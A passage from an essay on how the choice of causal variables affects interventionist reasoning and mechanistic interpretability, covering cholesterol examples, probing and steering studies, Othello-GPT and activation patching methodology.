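Adding the missing variables does not remove the need for a choice. Suppose the researchers learn about LDL and HDL but keep the total, T, in their vocabulary because their blood test measures it. They need one more quantity to describe a patient completely. HDL will do, since LDL is then T − HDL. So will LDL, or the difference D = LDL − HDL. The made-up formula for the risk becomes

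R = 10 + 0.1·T − 0.3·HDL,

R = 10 − 0.2·T + 0.3·LDL, or

R = 10 − 0.05·T + 0.15·D.

All three equations are true, and they give the same risk for every patient. But raising T by one unit while holding the other variable fixed increases the risk by 0.1 points in the first equation, and decreases it by 0.2 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Changing T and holding everything else fixed is a different action in each case, because "everything else" refers to a different variable in each equation.

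Spirtes generalizes this point in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. If one can convert a set of variables into another and back without losing information, both sets describe the same system completely. One of his examples has two switches, A and B, and a variable C that records whether they are in the same position. One can describe the system with C and A or with C and B. Changing C while holding A fixed requires flipping B, while changing C with B fixed requires flipping A. Because the example is symmetrical, there is no more reason to call one of these actions *the* manipulation of C than the other.

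*Green and grue causal variables* extends Spirtes's result to linear causal models in general. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. The definition looks contrived, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would have to define "green" in an equally contrived way, so we cannot choose between the two pairs of words by logic alone.

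Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory lacks effective constraints on the variables it uses. Choosing a variable's values raises the same difficulty. Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and an experimenter uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at every scarlet target and at no cyan one, so the experimenter finds a perfect dependence but no evidence that the pigeon would also peck at crimson.

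Woodward first defined causes relative to a set of variables. In 2008 he removed that set from his most general notion of a cause, a change that *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) discusses. Even with this change, the two clinics can agree that total cholesterol makes some difference to heart disease but still have no common answer about how large the difference is or whether it is good or bad.

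### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes another cause of the outcome along with its target. For example, a drug that lowers both LDL and blood pressure is fat-handed when used to test how LDL affects the heart. Woodward's conditions exclude it because it also affects the heart through blood pressure. The usual remedy is a drug that lowers LDL without changing blood pressure.

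No diet can change total cholesterol without changing LDL or HDL, because they are parts of the total. If an effect that runs through LDL counts as bypassing the total, nobody can intervene on the total. Dong notes that the usual conditions for an intervention assume that no variable in the model is logically tied to another. When a model includes both a quantity and its parts, one has to relax the conditions so that a route through the parts does not count as a violation. Both diets then qualify as proper interventions on total cholesterol, and the ambiguity returns.

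The choice of variables also determines which interventions are fat-handed. Spirtes considers two particles at positions p and q along a line, and two mixtures of those positions:

C = 2p + q and D = p + 2q.

If p = 2 and q = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to p = 0 and leaving the second in place gives C = 3 and D = 6. This intervention is clean in terms of positions but fat-handed in terms of C and D, since it changes both. To lower C from 7 to 4 while keeping D at 8, one has to move the first particle to 0 and the second to 4, which is clean in terms of C and D but fat-handed in terms of positions.

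Most people will feel that the positions are the real variables. Spirtes's explanation is that the particles are in different places, so changing C without changing D requires coordinated action at two places at once. He does not think this settles much, because inflation, national income and personality traits do not occupy separate regions of space. Real actions, such as passing a law or giving a drug, are also rarely guaranteed to change one variable at a time, whichever variables we use to describe them.

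### Can an experiment show that a variable is a bad one?

Woodward (2016) treats the choice of variables as a means to an end. If the end is causal explanation, some choices serve it better than others. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists the seven criteria Woodward proposed. Experiments or data can bear on most of them.

| A good variable | Possible test |
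|---|---|
| is a clear target for manipulation | mostly a matter of definition |
| has unambiguous effects on the variables of interest | set it to the same value in several ways and compare the outcomes |
| can vary independently of the others | try to change it while holding them fixed |
| satisfies the causal Markov condition | look for correlations that the proposed causes leave unexplained |
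| takes part in nearly deterministic relationships | see how much the outcome varies when its causes do not |
| takes part in stable relationships | repeat the experiment under different background conditions |
| belongs to a set whose causal graph is accurate | no direct test, since researchers are trying to discover the graph |

According to the causal Markov condition, once the direct causes of a variable are known, no other variable except its own effects gives further information about it. A violation of this condition can reveal a bad choice of variables. For example, if the two particles' positions are independent, the mixtures C and D will be correlated, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

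But passing the test does not show that a choice of variables is the right one. Suppose the positions p and q follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) of the same width. Their sum p + q and difference p − q are then also independent, so they pass the test too. Spirtes notes that in linear systems with Gaussian variables, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the condition.

Failing to notice a bad variable can lead to seriously wrong conclusions. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso consider two unrelated diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. A researcher who measures only the diseases and total cholesterol will find that each disease is correlated with the total, and that the diseases are independent overall but correlated among people with the same total. Standard search algorithms treat this pattern as the mark of two causes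 with a common effect, so they would identify the diseases as causes of total cholesterol.

Casini and colleagues also show how data can sometimes reveal the mistake. Independent component analysis separates the variation in a set of measurements into independent sources. Total cholesterol shares one source with each disease and has none of its own, which marks it as a mixture. The technique works only if the sources are non-Gaussian and the researchers have measured enough other variables. A variable is ill-defined only in relation to the others in the set, so total cholesterol would cause no trouble in a study of whether dairy food raises it.

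In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward (2018) describes a more direct test for experiments. To find out whether a few summary variables can replace many detailed ones, an experimenter varies the details while holding the summary variables fixed. If the outcome does not change, the details are irrelevant once the summaries are known. Total cholesterol fails this test in Spirtes and Scheines's first example, because swapping high LDL for high HDL lowers the risk from 80 to 10 per cent. It passes in their second example. The Alignment Forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* proposes a similar standard, that a variable's effect should be the same however one implements the variable at the lower level.

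Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only scientists who want causal explanations, and that practical limits restrict the choice of variables before the criteria apply. Researchers choose from the variables that their instruments can measure and their mathematics can handle, a constraint Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". They are therefore entitled to claim only that their variables are the best available, not that nature itself is divided up that way.

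### Directions are sums too

An activation's position along a direction, v·h, is a weighted sum of the units, just as total cholesterol is a sum of LDL and HDL. Many activations have the same v·h, and later layers may process them differently.

Rotating the axes of activation space produces another complete set of candidate variables. If a rotation Q turns h into Qh and a later unit's weights w into Qw, then

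(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h,

so the later unit receives exactly the same input as before. In GPT-2 Small, the activations that pass from one layer to the next have 768 entries, and it takes 294,528 angles to specify a rotation in a space of that size. Researchers disagree about whether the original units have a better claim to be the network's variables than rotated axes do, and the freedom is greater still if a variable may be any function of the activations and not only a weighted sum.

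Overwriting a single unit is a clean intervention only if the network's variables are its individual units. If the variables lie along other directions, overwriting a unit is fat-handed, because it changes every variable in which that unit has some weight. Patching along a direction changes many units at once, which is harmless if the direction is one of the network's variables but fat-handed if it mixes several.

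A patch along a direction is in one respect less ambiguous than a diet, because the formula for subspace patching sets every unit's new value by keeping the perpendicular components fixed. For cholesterol, a patch along the direction of the total would take equal amounts from LDL and HDL, keeping their difference the same. A cut of 20 would then raise the made-up risk by one point, as the equation with T and D predicts. But the formula keeps the difference fixed only because it is perpendicular to the total, and nobody has shown that it is the right quantity to hold fixed.

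The rule also depends on scale. Suppose we double the recorded HDL values and halve HDL's weight in every equation, so that all the risks stay the same. The weights for the total are now 1 for LDL and 0.5 for HDL. A patch along this new direction that lowers the total by 20 lowers LDL by 16 and HDL by only 4 on the old scale. The risk falls by 0.8 points instead of rising by one. Similarly, a network such as the three-unit one can store a quantity at twice the size and halve the weights that read it. The network computes the same function, but a patch "along the same variable" can have a different effect.

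Methods that find directions automatically still involve a choice of variables. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats features, the variables of a network's computation, as unseen entities that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. It needs no labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using it commits researchers to the theory that features lie along directions and that only a few are active at a time. Some designs also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

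They argue more generally that the best explanation of a network depends on which concepts a person already has and finds easy to understand, which makes explanations theory-laden. It also depends on the person's purpose, since a crude account may be enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing its safety. They still hold that an explanation can be right or wrong. It is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the network's real ones. This standard can rule out a false account of the algorithm, but it cannot distinguish a correct account from a rotated version of it, because both predict the same activations.

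### The interventionist's replies

Interventionists can reply that experiments reveal bad variables. Doctors stopped treating cholesterol as one thing without needing a theory of good variables. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, different low-cholesterol diets have noticeably different results, which is a sign that total cholesterol hides a relevant difference. If researchers can discover by experiment that a variable is a poor choice, the choice is a testable hypothesis rather than a dogma.

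This reply is sound, but it works only if people vary how they intervene. If every clinic had prescribed the same diet, the results would have agreed and the variable would have seemed well chosen. Similarly, if interpretability researchers all patch along a direction by the same perpendicular rule, their agreement may reflect the rule. To find an ambiguity, they would have to change v·h by the same amount in several ways, each time holding different quantities fixed.

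Researchers would also have to decide which changes Woodward's test should allow. In the three-unit network, a researcher might propose unit 3 as the variable that determines the output, fix it at 3 and vary the other units. If only unit 1 varies, the output stays at 3 and unit 3 passes the test. If unit 2 may change from 0 to 1, the output becomes 5 and unit 3 fails. Unit 2 is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so whether that change should count depends on whether off-distribution states should count. The sum of unit 3 and twice unit 2 passes whatever the researcher varies, but only because that sum is the network's output. Any output trivially determines itself, so a variable can pass the test without being informative.

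Another reply is that every causal claim needs a vocabulary, but this does not make the evidence circular. Choosing total cholesterol (T) and HDL as variables does not determine how T affects the heart, since its coefficient could still have turned out to be positive, negative or zero. This is Kosso's independence again, because the experiment relies on a vocabulary but not on the hypothesis it tests.

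The three equations for the risk support this reply. They give different values for "the effect of T", but they predict the same change in risk for a patient whose LDL goes from 140 to 120 while HDL stays at 60. Likewise, replacing one complete activation with another changes the output in the same way whatever axes are used to describe it. The choice of variables affects only the claim that a change was a change *in* a particular variable, not the result of a fully specified change.

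Many claims in interpretability, however, are of the latter kind. A cardiologist who asks whether total cholesterol affects the heart may treat the total as a convenient measure, but a researcher who says that a network represents grammatical number along direction v is usually proposing that v·h is one of the variables in which the network computes. The choice of variables is therefore part of the theory under test. A researcher who changes v·h in only one way, and records that verbs change from singular to plural, has assumed that part of the theory. The researcher would test it by also comparing v with rival directions and checking that equal changes in v·h have equal effects on the verb when different quantities are held fixed.

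## Decoding studies, and what happens when the decoded direction is changed

A decoding study also begins with a choice of variables. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) asked whether language models represent how demanding a question is. They used Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that sorts tasks into six levels from Remember to Create. They ran 1,128 questions through four models and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each question. The probes assigned about 90 per cent of new questions to the right level, against 16.7 per cent for random guessing.

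### Where theory enters

The labels came from two educational datasets, so the probes learned to reproduce educators' judgements. If a model sorts questions by an unnamed scheme that overlaps with Bloom's taxonomy, a probe will still score well and the researchers will describe the result in Bloom's terms. Most of the probes' mistakes were between neighbouring levels, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli take as a sign that the models represent the levels in order. But they note that people find neighbouring levels hard to tell apart, so part of the pattern may come from the labels.

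The dataset determines what else varies with the label. Questions labelled "Remember" tend to contain words such as "define" and "list", and those labelled "Create" tend to contain "design". A classifier that used only word frequencies got 73 per cent right, while a language model followed by a probe got 90 per cent. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude from this gap that the models encode more than surface wording. But a language model followed by a probe is also a classifier whose only input is the text, so what counts as "surface" depends on how much computation the comparison classifier may do.

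Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes making this choice explicit. The researcher declares a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from all of it. A probe's score is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a different kind of data because those data were less informative, and the networks extracted about as much of the available information as before. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the adjusted score went from 0.78 to 0.82.

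The family of classifiers matters because a strong enough one can do the work itself. Suppose we ask whether the three-unit network, with its activation (x, 0, x), represents "x lies between 2 and 4". A linear probe can only compare x with a single threshold, so it fails. A probe with a hidden layer of its own can apply two thresholds and succeed, although the network never computes anything of the kind. In general, if an activation preserves the input, it carries full information about every property that the input determines, and a sufficiently flexible classifier with enough data can read out any of them. (A similar problem affects interventions when the alignment map is too flexible.)

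Hewitt and Liang responded in 2019 with control tasks, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. They preferred probes that did much better on the real task than on the control, since a probe that also learns arbitrary labels may be memorising.

Most researchers now restrict themselves to linear probes. Even a linear probe can fit any labelling of 1,128 points in general position in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of one of the Bloom models, so only its accuracy on new questions is meaningful. Using linear probes also assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the usual reasoning, that later parts of a system can easily use whatever a linear readout can recover. They also mention small recurrent networks,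 trained to repeat sequences, that clearly store symbols non-linearly, but they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

The remaining step is from "decodable" to "represented". By the conditions that Geiger and colleagues take over from Harding, the network must also use the information, so Raimondi and Gabbrielli tried steering one of their models. They added the difference v between the average activation for Create questions and the average for a lower level, and let the probe score the result. The predicted level rose by 1 to 1.5 levels. This was almost certain to happen. If w is the probe's weights for Create minus its weights for the lower level, the push changes the balance between them by

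α(w·v),

which is positive for any probe that tells the two groups apart on average. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the push persists unless later layers cancel it. At deep layers, the probe's predictions still rose while the text broke down into phrases like "graph graph interpretation interpretation". Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that a shift in the probe's prediction is not sufficient evidence of a causal role, and they add examples of steered text. A proper test needs a measure of the output that does not depend on the probe.

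### Wrong answers that steering did not correct

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not match the reference answer, so the label covers blind guesses as well as misremembered facts.

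The team trained linear probes on activations from just before the answer and from its first few words. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best probe for each model scored between 0.583 and 0.726. In the five largest models, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors better than the probes did, with scores from 0.711 to 0.761.

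The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried three strengths in each direction, up to three standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

Roy and colleagues give two possible explanations. The direction may correlate with error without causing it, or pushing at one layer and one position may be the wrong intervention. They say they cannot decide between these from their experiments, although they lean towards the first when they discuss what the result means for interpretability.

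The study may also have found no effect because it measured whether answers became correct. A model that represents "I don't know this" might use that information to hedge or decline to answer, and pushing it towards "I know this" would not supply the missing fact. GPT-2 Small answered only 13 per cent of the questions correctly, and many of the other answers were probably not in its weights at all. The null result therefore counts against the idea that this direction controls accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that the models don't use the direction for anything. The test is also harder to trust because the correction rate stayed at exactly zero even when the models chose their words with some randomness. Resampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

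### Paper losses and wagers

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after a loss they have realised by selling. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents the difference between paper and realised outcomes and uses it when choosing a wager.

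The researchers built a direction at layer 18 from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the average activation for the "paper" versions from the average for the "realised" versions. The realised version lay further along this direction in 91 per cent of 756 new pairs. The figure was 81 per cent for 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision, 93 per cent for 28 pairs written by another model, DeepSeek, and 75 per cent for 12 more that concerned risky choices.

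In the steering test, Walsh and Barkett prompted Gemma for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. They shifted the activation at the last position of each of 648 prompts. Shifts of 50, 75, 100 and 150 units towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7, 8, 15 and 13 francs. A shift of 50 units towards "paper" also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case, and the risk level hardly changed.

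Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes were not simply too weak, because even a weak push in the opposite direction should have had the opposite effect. This does not follow, because a push that is too weak leaves only noise, which can have either sign, and their only push towards "paper" was no stronger than their weakest push towards "realised". A better argument is that the realised and paper versions of the wager and investment prompts differed by 137 units on average. If the researchers measured this on the same scale as the pushes, a push of 150 units was enough to cover the whole gap, so weakness alone probably does not explain the result.

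They also tried a positive control, a task on which the push should work if it works at all. They asked Gemma to label each scenario as realised or paper. It chose "realised" 14 per cent of the time without a push, 20 per cent after a push of 100 units towards "realised", and 12 per cent after an equal push towards "paper". These shifts are in the right direction but small, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The control used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Because the push barely changes how Gemma labels a scenario, it is a poor way to test whether the label affects Gemma's wagers.

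An analysis that left the activations unchanged gives stronger evidence that Gemma does not use the direction. If Gemma's wagers varied smoothly with its position along the direction, pairs that lay further apart should also have differed more in their wagers. The correlation was only 0.07, and for the risk level it was 0.001. A smooth dependence therefore looks unlikely, though Gemma's wagers could still depend on which side of some threshold the position falls.

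### A push that changed the motion

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, October 2026) reported a case in which steering did work. The team studied three open video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. All three are diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The team rendered 200 videos of a rolling ball with a physics simulator, so they knew the ball's exact motion, and trained linear probes to predict that motion from the activations.

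Probes on the part of the activation around the ball predicted its direction of travel with an R² between 0.87 and 0.99. In Wan and CogVideoX, these probes succeeded even when the input was so noisy that a probe on the input itself did no better than chance. When the team shuffled the labels among the videos, the probes' average R² fell to −0.056.

For steering, they picked 52 random starting points from which each model normally produced a ball rolling left. They then moved the activations at one layer towards the probe's "right" direction during the first quarter of the noise-removal steps. They used a separate object-tracking program to determine which way the ball rolled.

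| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolled right after the push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolled right after a prompt asking for it, with no push | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball rolled right after a push to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still rolled left after a push to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push to the left is the main control. If disturbing the activations were enough to scramble the motion, some balls should have rolled right after this push, but none did. The last row shows that the pushes also did damage. After a push in the direction the ball was already going, the tracking program could no longer identify clear leftward motion in two thirds of the Open-Sora videos. Pushing left may also prevent motion to the right, so a random push of the same size would have been a useful further control. Even so, the difference between the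 two pushes is strong evidence that the direction affects the motion, and the experiment could easily have failed.

The team also tried a simpler push, which failed. A video model has a separate activation for each small patch of the video, and the successful push used a different vector for each patch. When Kneifl and colleagues averaged the activations over all patches, a probe could still read the ball's direction well, with an R² of about 0.85 in Wan. But adding the resulting single vector to every patch did not steer the ball. Weak pushes had no clear effect, and strong ones ruined the video before the ball changed course. The ball occupies only a few patches, and the team estimated that averaging kept about 3 per cent of the signal.

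### An idle correlate or a badly chosen push?

If Kneifl and colleagues had stopped at the averaged direction, they would have found what the other two teams did, that a probe could decode the information but changing the direction did not control the models' behavior. They would have been wrong to conclude from this that the models do not use the information the probe decodes.

A null result can have several causes, as Duhem would have expected. The network may not use the information. It may use the information but read it along a different direction, at a different layer or at more positions than the researcher changed. The change may have been too small, or so large that it disrupted the computation. Or the researcher may have measured an output that the information does not affect.

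Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should count. Writing "idle" for the hypothesis that the network does not use the direction and "used" for its opposite,

P(idle | null) / P(used | null) = [P(idle) / P(used)] × [P(null | idle) / P(null | used)].

An idle direction will almost always give a null result, so the last factor is roughly 1 / P(null | used). If the push would reveal a used direction 95 times in 100, a null result multiplies the odds that the direction is idle by 20. If it would do so only 30 times in 100, a null result multiplies them by about 1.4. Positive controls help to show how likely the push is to reveal a used direction. Gemma's weak response in the labelling task suggests a factor much nearer to 1.4 than to 20.

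One reason a push can miss is that the best direction for reading a property is often not the direction in which the property changes the activation. Suppose one unit holds z + n, where z is the property and n is unrelated noise, and another unit holds n alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and reads z exactly. But when z rises by one in normal operation, the activation moves by (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's weights also lowers the second unit, which may disturb something else. Roy and colleagues avoided this by pushing along the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, as did Walsh and Barkett, but such a difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets. Walsh and Barkett concede that theirs may reflect a broad contrast between open and closed situations.

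Positive results are easier to interpret if controls rule out general disruption and success is measured independently of the probe. Even then, they don't establish which variable the researcher changed, as research on the board game Othello shows.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022; not the Li of the beaker study), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any line of the opponent's discs they enclose to their own colour. The model received only the names of the squares where players had moved, and learned to predict legal next moves. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation does not explain this low error rate, because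 a model trained without games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent, not much better than the rate of about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained model and about 25 per cent on the random network. The non-linear probes were therefore using something the model had learned, not only information that any network would preserve. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

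They then intervened by choosing a square and adjusting the activation step by step until the non-linear probe classified the disc there as the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, since later layers would otherwise draw on the unaltered board. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, and counted each legal move left out and each illegal move included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an intervention to 0.12 with one. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

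Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but labelled discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. In their tests, linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent, and non-linear ones 98.7 per cent.

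A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = m × t.

If an activation holds m and t along two separate directions, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with black at two opposite corners and white at the other two. No straight line separates black from white, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour, but a non-linear probe can do so by multiplying m and t. If the network does store m and t this way, the non-linear probes of 2022 were doing part of the computation that Li and colleagues attributed to the network.

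Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to intervene. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" vector for that square at every layer. They also tried to erase discs with the "empty" vector. The average numbers of errors were as follows.

| | Changing a disc's owner | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Adjusting activations with a non-linear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
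| Adding a linear probe's vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

As with the earlier method, the intervention did not work when it changed too few layers. A team that had intervened at only one layer might have reported that Othello-GPT's representation of the board had no effect on its output.

### What the first interventions had established

The interventions of 2022 showed that Othello-GPT uses information about the board, and this conclusion still holds after the change of labels. As in the beaker study, nobody had trained the model to do this. If altering the activations had changed only the probe's output, the predicted moves would not have matched the new board.

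The interventions would have succeeded whether or not black and white were among the network's own variables, so they did not show that they were. In any one position, t is fixed, so changing c is the same as changing m. For example, making a disc black when Black is to move is the same as making it "mine". The variables c and t describe the board as completely as m and t do, and the three variables are related in the same way as Spirtes's two switches and the variable that records whether they match. The method also computed a new adjustment for each position, so it could have pushed towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "yours" on White's, while the researchers described both as "towards black".

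Adding a fixed vector is a stricter test. The same "mine" vector has to make a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, whereas a fixed "black" vector would have to make it black whoever is to move. The success of the "mine" vector is therefore evidence about which variables the network represents, as well as about whether it uses them. Nanda and colleagues found further support in attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier moves. Some of these heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

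But a new set of labels for a probe, not an intervention, first pointed to the better description. Nanda and colleagues thought this showed the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also doubted that linearity always identifies the natural variable. Suppose a model of the physical world contains a unit that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher might call this a non-linear representation of distance, while another might call it a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

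The interventions also did not show that the network always relies on its representation of the board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network can compute moves without it. Changing the board representation in these late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so a representation can control the output when someone changes it even if the network could have produced the right moves without it.

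Later work has supported the finding that networks trained on Othello moves represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure shared by the directions decoded for different squares, and tests its account with the same kind of intervention.

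*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives some evidence on whether the network stores the board more than once. The researchers removed the directions that a linear probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three options. They concluded that the representation is unique, though they tested only for linear copies at one layer.

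Even if only one set of directions represents the board, pushing along many others can change it. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello together with variants of the game, including one in which enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked in every game. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and the disappearing-disc variant had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, yet steering the variant's board with the ordinary game's directions worked nearly as well as using its own. This works because a push along one direction also moves the activation along any other direction that is not perpendicular to it, here by about two thirds of the push's length. Steering vectors in general can therefore succeed without following the direction that the network itself uses.

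## Patching studies: whole states and learned directions

Whole-state patching doesn't require choosing a direction, because it replaces the entire activation at one place in the network. It also involves no training, so the patch can't have been fitted to produce the expected answer. But researchers must still choose a pair of inputs, a place in the network, a replacement value and a measure of success, and these choices affect which parts of the network seem to matter.

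### Choices in whole-state patching

Much of the evidence comes from a task that GPT-2 Small performs well. Given a sentence that begins with Mary and John going to a store and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this ability to a group of attention heads. Some detect the repeated name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

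*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested how well patching recovers these heads. In its procedure, a component counts as important if restoring its normal activation while the model processes a corrupted prompt brings back the original answer.

Researchers corrupt prompts mainly by swapping a key word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The MLP layers around layer 16 stood out with noise, but with swapped words the peak was a half to a fifth as high and hardly stood out. In the name task, the two methods picked out different heads. With noise, one head that normally helps by spotting the repeated name seemed to make the model perform worse.

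Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism itself by pushing the model into off-distribution states. The name movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name on normal prompts. After noise, they gave 26 per cent to the correct name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a word swap, but recovered only about half of it after noise.

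It also matters which words the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed both names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of the method found all three. They argue that different corruptions make patching trace different information, such as where a name stands or which name it is. The pair of prompts plays a role similar to a probe's labels, because a patch can only detect information that differs between the two prompts.

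The choice of metric can hide a component. Two heads in the name task make the model less likely to choose the correct name. After a word swap, the model gave that name a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by no more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. They missed one of the two heads because it caused a fall of 0.022. They did detect it when they measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

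Some studies restore several neighbouring layers at once, and the size of this window also affects the result. For windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A sharp peak may therefore reflect the combined effect of several layers rather than the effect of the layer at its centre.

Researchers also choose whether to patch normal values into the corrupted run or corrupted values into the normal run. Suppose again that a network stores x in two units and outputs the smaller value, with a normal input of 5 and a corrupted input of 3. Restoring either unit alone to 5 in the corrupted run leaves the output at 3, so neither unit seems to matter. Putting a 3 into either unit in the normal run lowers the output to 3, so both units seem to matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024)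 describes the first procedure as a test of whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour and the second as a test of whether it is necessary.

Some researchers replace an activation with zero, some with its average over many inputs, and others with its value on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a trained network. Averages can also mislead. If the inputs to the three-unit network average 3, replacing unit 3's activation with its average changes nothing when x = 3, even though that unit carries the whole signal.

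Researchers often combine many patches to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the same model and task can yield different circuits, depending on how researchers divide the network, which parts they replace and how they score the result. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore defines a task to include the prompts, the rule for correct answers and the measure of success.

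Backup components can also hide the effect of a patch, so an important head may seem to do little when a researcher removes it. Researchers first noticed this in the name task, where backup heads take over from disabled name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual heads in several models and on ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete.

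Most of these choices concern what to look for and whether to trust the instrument. They can mislead researchers, but they do not guarantee a positive result, since a patch at a given place may change nothing whichever option is chosen. A researcher might still try many options and report only the one with the sharpest peak. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the options in advance or reporting results for several of them.

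### Distributed alignment search

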